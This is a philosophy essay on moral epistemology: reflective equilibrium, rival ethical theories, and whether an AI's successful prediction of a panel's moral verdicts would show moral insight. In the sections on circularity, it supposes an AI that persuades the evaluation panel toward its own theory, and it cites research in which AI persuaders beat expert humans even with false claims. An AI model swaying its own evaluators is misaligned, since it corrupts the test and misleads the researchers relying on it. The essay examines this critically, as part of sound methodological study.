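Shelly Kagan argues that a moral theory should not contain "dangling" distinctions, which it treats as important without deriving them from anything more general. He imagines a slaveholder who finds that a principle based on skin colour matches his intuitions about when a gentleman must help someone being whipped, but the match does not justify the principle. Kagan thinks the distinction between doing and allowing harm also dangles, and he rejects it. If he is right, Foot's explanation of the trolley cases fails even where it matches people's verdicts.

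Zhao gives three replies. Most people accept some dangling distinctions after reflection, such as the one between friends and strangers. They are also very sure that drowning an innocent person is worse than failing to rescue her, perhaps surer than they are that every distinction needs a deeper explanation. And explanations have to stop somewhere. Kagan's stop at the difference between doing the most good and doing less, so he needs a reason to think one unexplained distinction is better than several. That reason looks like an appeal to simplicity. The slaveholder also profits from his principle, which is enough to make his intuitions suspect whether or not the principle has a deeper explanation.

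Rival traditions also claim that their explanations start from something more plausible. Many consequentialists appeal to what Mark Schroeder calls the Compelling Idea, that it is always permissible to do what has the best outcome. It is hard to see how making things go as well as possible could be wrong. Their opponents can keep the ordinary view that two murders are worse than one, whoever commits them. A consequentialist who thinks Nadia should spare the porter has to say that, relative to Nadia, one killing by her is worse than two by the gunmen. That consequentialist can still assert the Compelling Idea, but it loses some of its appeal.

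Neither consideration distinguishes between Parfit's three theories. His rule-consequentialism sometimes forbids the act with the best outcome, so like the other two it conflicts with the Compelling Idea, and none of the three requires an unusual ranking of outcomes.

### Other knowledge and new cases

A theory that contradicts well-established facts is probably false. Kant's defence of unequal marriage has this flaw, since it relied on the claim that husbands are naturally superior. Fit with other knowledge is a reason to believe a theory, or at least a reason not to reject it. But two equivalent theories can fit all the same facts. A psychologist could learn everything about Nadia, the gunmen and the porter without learning whether the killing is wrong because of the porter's dignity or because of how its outcome ranks.

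A moral claim's fit with existing institutions can be useful without being evidence that the claim is true. Baumann's *A New Position in Metaethics* considers a lawyer who wants governments to protect some human need and so argues that people have a human right to it. This argument will probably work best because international courts and treaties already recognise human rights. The lawyer can make it while remaining undecided about whether human rights exist.

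A fruitful scientific theory makes new predictions, and a fruitful moral theory gives verdicts on cases nobody has considered. Correct verdicts may support the theory over rivals that disagree. Two theories that always give the same verdicts are equally fruitful, but one may be easier to apply. For example, philosophers sometimes recast a theory of duties as a ranking of outcomes so that they can use decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty.

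Jussi Suikkanen recommends choosing theories this way, using consequentialism for climate change, where policies affect enormous numbers of people in uncertain ways, and contractualism for small matters such as a broken promise. This is sensible advice about which theory to use as a tool, but it would be odd advice about which to believe, because the two give incompatible accounts of what makes an act wrong.

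### Can anti-realists prefer simple theories?

Zhao uses "radical moral theorizing" to mean preferring a simple and deep theory even when it contradicts many ordinary judgments. He argues that moral realists may be able to justify this but that anti-realists probably can't. He counts as a realist anyone who thinks there are moral truths in a substantial sense, even if those truths depend on human minds. This includes most constructivists, so his argument against anti-realists applies mainly to expressivists.

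His reason is that the argument about identical essays concerns which explanation of the facts is more likely to be true, so an expressivist who denies that there are moral facts can't use it in that form. She might prefer a simple theory because it is easier to use, but Zhao replies that people already make most everyday moral judgments quickly and without effort, while a utilitarian might need a long calculation to reach the same judgment. Even if the simple theory were more convenient, nobody could say how many firm verdicts a given gain in convenience is worth.

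The philosopher Jonathan Bennett defended his liking for general principles as a personal wish to be "whole and interconnected". Zhao objects that morality makes demands on other people. He thinks someone whose taste for tidy theories leads her to utilitarianism shouldn't condemn others for refusing to kill one person to save five, just as one member of a group shouldn't insist that they all watch a film when everyone else wants to go to the park.

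This objection may also count against moral judgments that were right. On an expressivist view, all moral judgments rest on attitudes, including those of an early opponent of slavery whose neighbours nearly all approved of it. She was still right to condemn them. Zhao could reply that the opponent of slavery cared about the enslaved people, while Bennett cares about tidiness. That is a real difference, but it concerns which attitudes are worth acting on, not how many people share them.

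An anti-realist can also use the defence based on noisy data. Suppose she wants a theory that matches her own settled attitudes, and she knows that some of her verdicts come from tiredness or the wording of a question. A simpler theory may then be better at predicting what she will think tomorrow than a complicated one that reproduces every slip. This gives her a reason to correct mistakes, but no reason to give up an attitude she still holds whenever she thinks carefully. Zhao's conclusion about radical theorizing therefore still stands, although anti-realists have more use for simplicity than his three kinds of justification suggest.

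Quasi-realists are expressivists who try to justify talk of moral truth. They hold that saying "it is true that cruelty is wrong" adds nothing to saying "cruelty is wrong". They could perhaps restate the argument for unity using degrees of confidence in moral claims. Zhao doubts it, citing an objection from Michael Smith. Attitudes such as disapproval vary in strength, but their strength seems to reflect how wrong a person thinks an act is, so nothing is left to reflect how sure she is. Someone can be certain that littering is slightly wrong and unsure whether eating meat is seriously wrong. Nicholas Makins has suggested that being sure means not being ambivalent. Zhao sees no reason why ambivalence should obey the rules of probability, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it can't. People do say that an act is "probably wrong", so quasi-realists need an account of moral confidence anyway.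 If they find one, Zhao's argument against them will be much weaker.

### Shulman's proposal

So far nobody has shown how much weight simplicity should get in ethics. Carl Shulman has proposed an experiment that might settle this. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes it in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a July 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to follow different "epistemic constitutions", or rules of reasoning. One might give simplicity much more weight than another, trust intuitions less, or prefer intuitions about general principles to intuitions about cases. The developers would see which AIs did best on questions with checkable answers, for example in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then ask the best ones about ethics and trust their answers.

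The proposal assumes that rules that work well on checkable questions also work well on moral ones. Bentham's Bulldog admits they might not, since scientific reasoning may mostly consist of finding simple theories that fit the data. A fixed weight for simplicity would be especially unlikely to transfer, because more accurate data can justify more complexity. An AI that learned to reason from precise physical measurements might therefore trust moral verdicts far too much.

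A more flexible rule would adjust the weight to the amount of error in the data. The AI could estimate some of this error by asking people the same question twice, or in different words. This would not detect a prejudice that everyone in the sample held consistently, and ethics has no answer key to reveal one.

Deontically equivalent theories are a harder problem for the proposal. Suppose two AIs reason identically except when theories agree about everything observable, in which case one believes the simplest theory and the other suspends judgment. They differ only on questions nobody can check, so they will get the same score on every question that can be checked. The developers could still favour the first AI because it treats simplicity the same way everywhere, but then they would be relying on their own taste for a uniform rule rather than on test results.

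Starting intuitions might also matter more than rules of reasoning. Suppose two AIs follow the same rules, but one starts out convinced that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, and the other that it hardly matters. Both may end up with simple, consistent theories that disagree about farming. Similarly, Freivogel's simulated agents all followed the same rules but often ended up in different equilibria.

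Bentham's Bulldog replies that the training might improve the intuitions too. People often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and a superintelligence presumably wouldn't make that mistake. But he also expects AIs to absorb many human intuitions from the text they learn from, which could include human prejudices. Being good with large numbers would help an AI compare the suffering of a thousand chickens with that of a million, but not work out how much one chicken's suffering matters.

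He suggests combining the answers of several of the best AIs, and argues that if this method can't give us confidence in an AI's philosophy, it is hard to see what could. Developers might also include moral questions in the test, but the ones everyone agrees on would screen out bad rules without separating the good ones, and the disputed ones have no agreed answers. The proposal could still help find AIs that weigh evidence carefully and notice inconsistencies. Those are good qualities in a moral philosopher, though two philosophers who have them can disagree about whether simplicity is a sign of truth.

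### If no virtue decides

Baumann draws a sceptical conclusion from the possibility that no virtue settles the matter. His argument, adapted from one in the philosophy of science, has three premises:

1. Even our best moral theories have deontically equivalent rivals.
2. Some of those rivals are equally believable.
3. When two rival theories are equally believable, people should not believe either.

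It follows that people should not believe even the best moral theories. Baumann first used a version of the argument in 2018 against Parfit, who had thought that agreement between the main traditions supported moral realism.

The second premise is much harder to establish than the first. Sceptics can defend it by accepting that virtues are evidence of truth but arguing that they don't settle this contest. One theory may be simpler while another has a more natural account of good outcomes, and there may be no common scale for comparing the two advantages. Sceptics can instead deny that virtues are evidence of truth at all. Baumann notes that nobody can use both defences, and he thinks sceptics in ethics can manage with the first, which is milder. Moral theories aim to cover the whole of morality, so these sceptics need only one equally good rival to the best theory, whereas a sceptic about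 science would need to find a rival for theory after theory, in biology, chemistry and so on.

That rival still has to be as good as the original. If the AI's theory consists of five short principles and its consequentialized copy needs a long and strange ranking of outcomes, someone who thinks simplicity is evidence of truth can believe the original. Parfit's theories help the sceptic more because they are about equally simple, but the argument then depends on Parfit having found the best theories and shown that they agree. Baumann doesn't claim that Parfit did. In *Skepticism and a New Metaethical Position*, his introduction to this part of the book, he warns that this part is much more speculative than what comes before.

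The third premise resembles a common view about disagreement, that a person should suspend judgment when equally informed and careful people disagree with her. Some philosophers think she may keep her opinion, but Baumann, following Crispin Wright, replies that this is especially hard to defend in ethics. An astronomer may have evidence that her colleagues will never have, because she happened to be observing on the right night. Kantians and consequentialists have all thought about the same cases, so neither side can claim that advantage. A Kantian who claims she can just see that her explanation is correct has to admit that no verdict supports it over its rivals, that it is no simpler than they are, and that excellent philosophers can't see that it is correct.

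She might reply that philosophers also disagree about whether to suspend judgment when they disagree, so the third premise casts doubt on itself. She could also divide her confidence between the theories instead of suspending judgment. Baumann finds it hard to make sense of someone who is 30 per cent Kantian and 25 per cent consequentialist, but people often divide their confidence between rival explanations, as a doctor does before test results come back. Still, this response mostly changes the wording of his conclusion, because if two incompatible theories are equally probable, neither can be more than 50 per cent likely, which is too low for belief.

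### Believing the verdicts without the explanation

None of this shows that people are wrong about which acts are right. Baumann therefore proposes a position he calls *constructive deonticism*, modelled on Bas van Fraassen's view of science. In 1980 van Fraassen argued that science aims at theories that are "empirically adequate", meaning correct about everything observable. In his view, a scientist who accepts a theory of electrons believes what it implies about observable things and commits to working with it. The theory's claims about electrons are literally true or false, but the scientist need not believe them. Van Fraassen regards simplicity as a practical advantage with no bearing on truth.

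Constructive deonticism holds that ethics aims at theories that are correct about which acts are right and wrong. Someone who accepts such a theory believes its verdicts but not its account of what makes them correct. She can know that Nadia must not kill the porter without deciding whether the reason is his dignity or the ranking of outcomes. She can choose between equivalent theories by their usefulness, as Suikkanen recommends.

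Philosophers usually count a view as moral realism if it holds that people can know some moral truths, so this position is realist. Baumann doubts that many realists would want it. Van Fraassen's view counts as anti-realist in the philosophy of science because it gives up on knowledge of the underlying explanation, and Baumann thinks a realism on which we can never know why anything is wrong is at best second-class.

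One worry is that verdicts and explanations may not be very different. Van Fraassen can use the limits of human eyesight to separate the observable from the unobservable, even if the boundary is vague, but people have no sense organ that detects that an act is wrong without detecting why. On Baker's view, an explanation is also just a more general verdict: this lie is wrong because lying is wrong, and lying is wrong because it is wrong to treat people as mere tools. If Baker is right, someone who believes the verdicts has no principled point at which to stop accepting more general ones. Baumann answers that the constructive deonticist must insist that explanations are more than generalisations, and he admits that this still needs an argument.

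Another worry is that doubt about explanations will lead to doubt about verdicts. Many people think a verdict is better justified if a plausible principle supports it, and Baumann advises them not to believe the principles. He replies that people may have good reason to believe that Nadia must not kill the porter, whatever any theory implies. This reply also keeps the sceptical argument from undermining itself by rejecting the verdicts it uses as evidence.

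The reply works best for cases that people have already judged. In a new case, such as how to treat a conscious machine, they may have no firm verdict and may want to rely on a theory. Baumann denies that agreement between the theories can help here, because a verdict gains nothing from the support of theories that nobody should believe. That seems too strong. A detective may be sure that one of three sisters took the car without knowing which. If all three live in Leeds, she can be sure that the thief does too. Likewise, someone who is confident that one of three equivalent theories is true can rely on the verdict the theories share without knowing which is true. How confident they should be depends on how likely it is that the true theory is one nobody has thought of yet.

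## Is it circular to test a moral theory against reflective verdicts?

The AI in the experiment builds its theory from one set of moral verdicts, and the researchers test the theory against another set. Critics say this only compares moral opinions with more moral opinions. Mendeleev's predictions were confirmed when chemists found the elements he had predicted, but no similar discovery can show whether Nadia may kill the porter.

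### Can anyone observe that an act is wrong?

Quine (1978), in *On the Nature of Moral Values*, regretted what he called the "methodological infirmity" of ethics. A scientist can check a prediction against natural events, which happen regardless of what her theory implies. People can observe acts too, but Quine thought they could only use their own moral standards to judge whether an act was right. According to *Quine on Ethics* (1998), this led him to contrast moral judgments with judgments that are true or false.

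The AI experiment has this problem too. The AI predicts that the panel will call an act wrong, and the researchers can observe whether it does. The result could surprise everyone, but it only shows what people say about the act. To conclude anything about the act itself, the researchers have to assume that the panel's moral standards are sound, and Quine's point was that they can only check those standards against other moral standards.

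Gilbert Harman gave the challenge its best-known form in *Ethics and observation* (1977). He imagines someone who turns a corner and sees children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. She sees that this is wrong without having to work it out. Harman compares her to a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and immediately thinks, "There goes a proton." Both observations depend on background beliefs, since nobody could see that children were burning a cat without knowing something about children, cats and fire. Either observation can conflict with a general principle, and the observer must then decide which to give up.

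Harman says the two observations differ in what explains them. The physicist's thought is evidence for his theory because the best explanation of why he had it includes a real proton, which caused the trail he saw. If his training and expectations could explain the thought equally well without a proton, the thought would not be evidence for one. To explain the onlooker's reaction to the burning cat, we need to mention the children, the petrol, the cat and the onlooker's moral upbringing. We don't seem to need the further fact that burning the cat is wrong, and if we don't, her reaction is evidence about her but not about morality.

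Harman compares ethics with mathematics, which also deals with things nobody can observe. He argues that observations support mathematics indirectly, because physicists use it to explain what they observe, but he finds no similar role for moral principles. He also considers children who burn the cat *because* it is wrong, and replies that their belief that it is wrong explains the act just as well, whether or not the belief is true.

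### Sturgeon and Boyd on background theories

Nicholas Sturgeon answered Harman with a test for whether a fact is relevant to an explanation, which a 2009 MIT OpenCourseWare handout on his *Moral Explanations* sets out. If a fact is irrelevant, what we are trying to explain would have happened even if that fact had been different. If the children had not been acting wrongly, they would have been doing something else, such as washing the cat, because an act can't change from wrong to permissible while everything else about it stays the same. The onlooker would not have condemned them for that, so the wrongness of the act seems relevant to her reaction. Sturgeon similarly argues that if slavery had been less bad, it would have caused less suffering, and the movement against it in the United States would probably have grown more slowly.

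Harman may instead have been asking whether the onlooker would have reacted the same way if the children had burned the cat exactly as they did but this had not been wrong. Sturgeon grants that she would. But if vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, a physicist who believed they did would still have thought he saw a proton. Both observers rely on background beliefs that could be badly mistaken, so Sturgeon concludes that Harman has not found a special problem for ethics.

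Harman's objection still has some force after this reply. We can explain the onlooker's reaction by her dislike of cruelty and the cat's pain, and adding that the act was wrong doesn't obviously improve the explanation. Physicists can describe how a proton produces a trail and check the steps with other instruments. Nobody can do the same for how wrongness produces a reaction unless wrongness consists in something like the cat's pain, and moral theories disagree about whether it does.

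Sturgeon's test identifies some worthless verdicts. A man who dislikes children might condemn them whatever they did to the cat, in which case the wrongness of the act plays no part in his verdict. Researchers could discover this by changing the story. But the slaveholder in Kagan's example does change his verdict when the facts change, because he cares about the colour of the victim's skin, which is morally irrelevant.

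Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, argues that no scientific test is free of theory. Scientists use their current theories to design experiments, build instruments and decide which new ideas are plausible enough to investigate. When they learn more about something they can't observe directly, they often change the way they measure it. Boyd thinks that this makes science more reliable, provided that the theories are already roughly true, because such theories lead to better instruments, which lead to better theories. He describes this process as reflective equilibrium, and concludes that using the same method in ethics doesn't show that people are inventing moral truths rather than discovering them. He compares moral intuitions to an experienced physicist's feel for a problem, which can be reliable even if she can't put all her reasons into words.

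Boyd's argument depends on the proviso about starting beliefs. Seventeenth-century chemists began with a theory of tiny particles that was far from the truth but right in ways that let their successors improve it. Boyd accepts that a moral realist must explain how moral reasoning also began with beliefs true enough to build on, and what takes the place of observation.

Boyd himself suggests that goodness consists of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship and control over one's life, and that tend to support one another. On this view, political history provides something like experiments. He thinks, for example, that people could see how deeply wrong slavery was only after they had learned something from the first limited democracies about how people can live together. Boyd offers this as one possible defence of realism and doesn't claim to prove it. Someone who rejects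 his account of goodness could accept the history and reply that it shows what people need, which may differ from what is right.

Even so, Boyd and Sturgeon make it hard to dismiss a moral test merely because it depends on moral beliefs. By that standard, physicists could not use instruments designed using physics. Whether a test is circular depends on how it relies on the theory being tested.

### Four ways to judge a nurse's lie

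Suppose the AI's theory implies that a lie is wrong only if it leaves somebody worse off. In one held-out case, a nurse named Tom falsely tells a dying man that the man's estranged son has phoned to ask after him. The lie comforts the man, and nobody ever finds out. The AI predicts that the panel will say Tom was permitted to tell it. The panel could agree with the AI for several bad reasons.

The researchers might define "reflective" so that only verdicts that agree with the theory count. They could say that a reflective person has overcome her squeamishness about harmless lies. Anyone who condemns Tom would then count as unreflective, and the researchers would leave out her verdict. Rawls avoided this circularity by defining competent judges without mentioning the conclusions they reach.

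They might instead define reflection fairly but then discard the verdicts they don't like. One panel member condemns Tom at eleven at night, and the researchers exclude her because she must have been tired. They keep two people who approved of the lie at midnight. Harman is right that people sometimes have good grounds to reject an observation in ethics, as in science, but these researchers looked for mistakes only among the verdicts that went against the theory. Doing this can make a worthless theory look accurate. If the theory matches 50 verdicts out of 100, and the researchers find excuses to discard 40 of the 50 it got wrong, it will match 50 of the remaining 60, or 83 per cent.

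The AI might also have influenced the panel. Suppose the panel members discuss honesty with it for fifteen minutes before they read about Tom, and it gives them a dozen examples of truths that did nothing but harm. If they then approve of Tom's lie, the AI has predicted a verdict it helped to produce. The same thing could happen without an AI if every member had taken a course from a supporter of the theory.

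Even if nobody does any of this, the two sets of verdicts may contain the same mistakes because they come from the same source. Perhaps all the people who judged the four hundred cases grew up in a place where nurses and doctors routinely deceived the dying, and nobody thought to object. If they were wrong not to object, the AI will have learned their mistake from the first three hundred cases, and the panel will repeat it in the other hundred.

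### Could the verdict have gone the other way?

In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), the philosopher of science Clark Glymour argued that scientists may use a theory to interpret the evidence for one of its own hypotheses, and may even assume the hypothesis itself in doing so, provided the procedure does not guarantee a favourable result whatever the evidence turns out to be. He called this method *bootstrapping*.

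Rosenkrantz, in *Why Glymour Is a Bayesian*, explains the condition with one of Glymour's examples. Two rival systems of astronomy shared the hypothesis that planets further from the centre take longer to complete their orbits. Copernicus's system put the sun at the centre, which lets astronomers work out the relative sizes of the orbits from the planets' positions in the sky. Venus appears to stray further from the sun than Mercury does, so its orbit must be larger, and the hypothesis implies that it takes longer to go round. Astronomers can check this by timing how long each planet takes to return to the same position relative to the earth and sun. Mercury takes about 116 days and Venus 584, as the hypothesis requires. Astronomers used Copernicus's theory to interpret these observations, but the hypothesis would still have failed if the two figures had been the other way round.

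In Ptolemy's earth-centred system, observations did not determine the relative sizes of the orbits. Astronomers put the planets in order by assuming that the slower ones were further away. They could hardly then count the order of the planets as evidence for the assumption, since no observation could have produced a different result.

A moral theory can also help with its own test in a harmless way. Because the AI's theory is about who is left worse off, the researchers might make sure the story mentions how the dying man felt after Tom spoke to him. A supporter of another theory might have left this out, but the panel can read it and still condemn Tom. However, no panel can go against the theory if the researchers count only people who approve of harmless lies as reflective, if they discard every unfavourable verdict, or if the AI wins over everyone who would have given one. Researchers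 can prevent these problems by settling the rules before they see any verdicts and by keeping the AI and its theory away from the panel.

Even if a theory can fail a test, it may be very unlikely to. Rosenkrantz suggests that a test is stringent if a false conjecture would probably fail it. Suppose a true moral theory would match an uninfluenced panel's verdict in 90 per cent of cases and a false one in 50 per cent. Suppose also that the AI persuades some of the panel members who would have disagreed with its theory to agree. The table shows how strongly ten correct predictions in a row would favour the true theory over the false one, if the cases are independent.

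| Share of disagreeing verdicts the AI reverses | Chance of a match if the theory is true | Chance of a match if it is false | Likelihood ratio after ten matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% | 357 |
| Half | 95% | 75% | 11 |
| Four-fifths | 98% | 90% | 2.3 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 1 |

When the AI reverses four-fifths of the verdicts that disagree with the false theory, the theory can still get a case wrong, but ten correct predictions provide almost no evidence for it.

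David Christensen objected in *Glymour on evidential relevance* (1983) that Glymour's condition allows clearly irrelevant evidence to confirm a hypothesis, and he argued in *The irrelevance of bootstrapping* (1990) that Glymour's revised version doesn't solve the problem. So even if a moral theory could have failed a test, passing it may not be evidence that the theory is true, though it is certainly no evidence if the theory could not have failed.

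### How easily could an AI talk the panel round?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, measured how much conversation with an AI changes people's opinions. In four preregistered experiments, they analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Three of the experiments were about British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader for about 15 minutes. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

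Across the first two experiments, the AI systems moved people about 13.9 points towards the position they were arguing for, compared with the control group. The 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved people 8.3 points. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm moved people 6.9 points, and ordinary members of the public 4.7. None of the 275 human persuaders in these experiments had an estimated effect larger than the AI's average.

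In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave an average of 21 pence more than the control group, while those who talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to come largely from the amount of information it can produce. It wrote 294 words per message on average and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached to beat it. The more claims a persuader made that could be checked, the more people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants were also very poor at noticing a persuader's false claims.

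If false claims persuade people about as well as true ones, the panel's change of mind in the moral experiment is poor evidence that the AI's arguments were good. This weakens one defence someone might give for letting the AI argue with the panel, which is that wide reflective equilibrium requires people to consider arguments for rival theories. The panel may sometimes agree with the AI because its arguments are good, but we can't infer that from the agreement alone.

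The policy questions were not moral cases, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. An AI that only answered the panel's questions might have much less effect. But an effect near this size would be enough to change verdicts. If a panel rated Tom's lie 43 out of 100 on average, where 50 is neutral, a shift of 13.9 points would raise the rating to about 57, from mild disapproval to mild approval. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also larger among people who knew less about the issue, and a panel may know very little about a moral case that nobody has considered.

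When the researchers surveyed some of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The donors' new decisions showed no detectable effect after about four and a half months. A verdict that someone gives right after talking to the AI may therefore not be a reflective one.

### When the panel repeats the AI's mistakes

Keeping the AI away from the panel does not correct shared mistakes, like the one Kant's neighbours made about marriage. Suppose that twenty of the hundred held-out cases are about farm animals, and that everyone whose verdicts the researchers used grew up mistakenly thinking that an animal's pain hardly matters. The panel gets those twenty cases wrong and the other eighty right. The AI's theory was fitted to verdicts with the same prejudice, and it matches the panel in ninety-one cases, including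 all twenty about animals. A rival theory that is right about every case matches the panel in only eighty.

| | Matches with the panel | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's theory | 91 | 71 |
| The true theory | 80 | 100 |

The AI's theory could have failed this test, and the researchers did nothing wrong, but the test still favours the worse theory.

Richard Brandt had a similar worry about reflective equilibrium. He argued in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that making beliefs fit together gives us a reason to accept them only if some of them are already credible, independently of how well they fit. Reports of observations have this independent credibility, but nobody had shown that moral convictions do. Brandt denied that a person's confidence in a moral conviction is a reason to think it true. Without some other reason, he thought, reflective equilibrium merely rearranges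 people's prejudices. The AI's ninety-one successes show that a theory drawn from some of a community's convictions also fits most of the others, which is just more evidence that the convictions fit together.

Brandt's alternative was to rely on facts and logic as far as possible. He asked what people would want, and what moral code they would support, after thinking about all the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. This might well remove a prejudice based on ignorance of what pigs can feel. But some people could watch a pig suffer every day and still not care, and Brandt's procedure would not change their indifference.

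Robert Cummins compared intuitions to scientific instruments in *Reflection on Reflective Equilibrium* (1998). When Galileo reported what he had seen in the sky through his telescope, people could reasonably ask whether the telescope had produced it. They could check by pointing the telescope at a distant building and then walking over to look. Cummins argued that philosophers have never calibrated their intuitions like this, and that doing so would require another way to find the right answers, which would make the intuitions unnecessary.

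The second half of the dilemma is too strong. Galileo could check his telescope on buildings and still need it for Jupiter's moons, and moral philosophers might check intuitions on easy cases before using them on hard ones. But they would need some cases whose answers they could learn without moral intuition. Verdicts that depend on a factual mistake are probably the closest they can get. Until the 1980s, for example, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed that newborns felt little pain. We can find out that those doctors were wrong about the pain, and from that we learn something about how far to trust people who judge without knowing the facts, but we don't learn how well they judge once they know them.

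In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone who believes that people are morally required to kill at random from time to time. He is calm, confident and well informed, he has nothing to gain, and he carefully adjusts his other beliefs until they fit with this one. He has followed the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly, but his conclusion is not reasonable. We could require people to start only from judgments they are justified in holding, which would exclude his. But then most of the important work would be identifying those judgments beforehand, and the method doesn't include a way to do that.

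If everyone on a panel thought as he does, an AI that had learned from similar people might predict all hundred of the panel's verdicts correctly. The researchers would have no reason to trust the AI's theory, but they couldn't learn this from the results. They would reject the panel because they could see that random killing is wrong, which is itself a moral judgment they can't check from outside morality.

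### Are moral verdicts any worse off than eyesight?

We can't check eyesight entirely independently either. Anyone who tests her eyes has to read the results, and if she uses her hands or ears instead, she needs some reason to think those are reliable. Memory has the same problem, because a woman who checks her memory of last Tuesday against her diary relies on memory to know that the diary is hers and that written entries don't change on their own. If it were reasonable to trust only the sources of belief that we can calibrate independently, we should trust almost none of them.

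The philosopher Michael Huemer defends moral intuition along these lines in *Moral Knowledge*, arguing that it is reasonable to assume things are as they appear, other things being equal. Burning a cat for fun appears wrong to most people, so they can reasonably believe it is wrong until they find a reason for doubt. Daniels gave a different reply to Brandt, that it was too early to demand an explanation of why moral judgments are credible. Scientists can now explain why observations are credible, but they needed a great deal of theory to do it, and people relied on their eyes long before anyone understood how eyes work.

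Both replies are partly right. It would be odd to suspend judgment about the cat until someone had proved that moral judgments are reliable. But random killing presumably appears right to the man who believes in it, so a defender of Huemer's principle has to explain why other things are not equal in that man's case. The obvious explanation is that nearly everyone else disagrees with him.

Disagreement is also where the comparison with eyesight starts to fail. Eyesight has passed many checks that it could have failed. A box that feels square in the dark usually looks square when the light comes on. Two strangers who count the chairs in a room nearly always get the same number. These checks rely on the senses, but they satisfy Glymour's condition because the senses could have contradicted one another.

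People who see things differently can often find out who is missing something. A colour-blind man who can't tell a red card from a green one can mark the backs, shuffle the cards and ask his friends one at a time which is which. If they all get it right every time, he has excellent evidence that they can see a difference, though he still can't see it himself. A vegetarian who thinks her neighbours are blind to the wrongness of eating meat has no similar way to convince them. They can agree with her about everything that happens on the farm and still say that she is seeing something that isn't there.

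Boyd admits that hard questions in science usually seem to get answered eventually, while hard moral questions often seem to stay open. He replies that some moral questions may have no determinate answer, just as there may be no fact about whether a population halfway between two species belongs to one or the other. He may well be right, but this would not help the researchers much, because a panel's verdict on a question with no answer can't show that either of two theories is correct.

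If the questions do have answers, disagreement shows that somebody is making mistakes. Suppose two panels judge the same hundred cases and disagree about thirty. One panel is wrong in each of those thirty, so together they have made at least thirty mistakes, and one panel has made at least fifteen. Their agreement about the other seventy sets no upper limit on their mistakes, because both panels could be wrong about all seventy.

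Agreement is better evidence when the people who agree are unlikely to make the same mistake. Two panels from the same town may have learned the same prejudice at school. If people with very different religions, histories and ways of life all condemn torture for fun, their upbringing is less likely to have misled them. But however many panels agree, their members are all human and might share a bias in favour of humans over other animals.

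The comparison with eyesight therefore works best for verdicts that people of very different backgrounds share, such as the one about the burning cat. But serious moral theories imply that verdict too. They are more likely to differ on eating meat or lying to the dying, where reflective people also disagree.

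## Would successful prediction show insight into morality or into human psychology?

Suppose the researchers avoid every kind of circularity, and the AI still predicts ninety-one of the hundred held-out verdicts. It may have found a good moral theory, or it may have learned how the panel thinks.

Asha and Ben work for the same judge, and both can predict most of her rulings. Asha knows the law and expects the judge to apply it. Ben knows little law, but he has noticed that the judge sides with tenants against landlords and loses patience with lawyers who interrupt her. Ben may well predict more rulings than Asha, because he also predicts the judge's mistakes. Someone who wants to know what the law is should still ask Asha.

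An AI that has learned from three hundred of the panel's verdicts and an enormous amount of human writing could easily be like Ben. Harman argued that we can explain an onlooker's reaction to a burning cat by her upbringing, without assuming any moral facts. The AI's success might show that it has learned, in some detail, which upbringings produce which reactions.

### How often should a true theory agree with the panel?

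Suppose every verdict is a yes or a no. The theory is right in a share *q* of cases, and the panel is right in a share *p*. They agree when both are right, and also when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give. If their errors are independent, they agree in a share

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

of cases. A theory that is right 90 per cent of the time and a panel that is right 80 per cent of the time will agree in 72 + 2 = 74 per cent of cases. A perfectly true theory will agree with the same panel in 80 per cent, because it disagrees every time the panel makes a mistake. No theory whose errors are independent of this panel's can do better than that.

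A good model of the panel can predict its verdicts better than a perfectly true moral theory can, because the model also predicts the panel's mistakes. Suppose the model gets 95 per cent of the verdicts right. The table compares it with the true theory, assuming the hundred cases are independent.

| Matches out of 100 | Explanation the result favours | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | True theory | 1.2 million |
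| 85 | True theory | 490 |
| 89 | Neither | 1 |
| 91 | Model of the panel | 24 |
| 95 | Model of the panel | 12,000 |

The AI's ninety-one matches therefore favour the psychological explanation by 24 to 1, whereas eighty matches would have been overwhelming evidence for the true theory. Each match above eighty-nine makes it less likely that the AI was simply applying a true theory.

These figures depend on the panel being right 80 per cent of the time. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, a true theory and a good model of the panel should both match it in about ninety-five cases, so we couldn't tell them apart by counting matches. Nobody can look up how often a panel is right about morality.

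The researchers might try to estimate a panel's accuracy by comparing two panels. If both have accuracy *p* and their errors are independent, they will agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement in 68 per cent of cases would then mean that each panel is right either 80 per cent of the time or only 20 per cent of the time. If the panels share a prejudice, they will agree more often than they would with independent errors, so the estimate will be too high.

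### When the theory and the panel make the same mistakes

The AI's errors are unlikely to be independent of the panel's, because it learned from people like them. If the theory is wrong in a share *a* of cases, the panel in a share *b*, and both in a share *c*, they agree in

1 − *a* − *b* + 2*c*

of cases. Suppose each is wrong a fifth of the time. They agree in 60 per cent of cases if they never make the same mistake, in 68 per cent if their errors are independent, and in all of them if they always make the same mistakes.

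A completely true theory shares none of this panel's errors, so it still agrees with the panel in only 80 per cent of cases. Shared errors can raise agreement only for theories that are partly false. In the earlier example about farm animals, they made the AI's theory match the panel more often than the true theory did.

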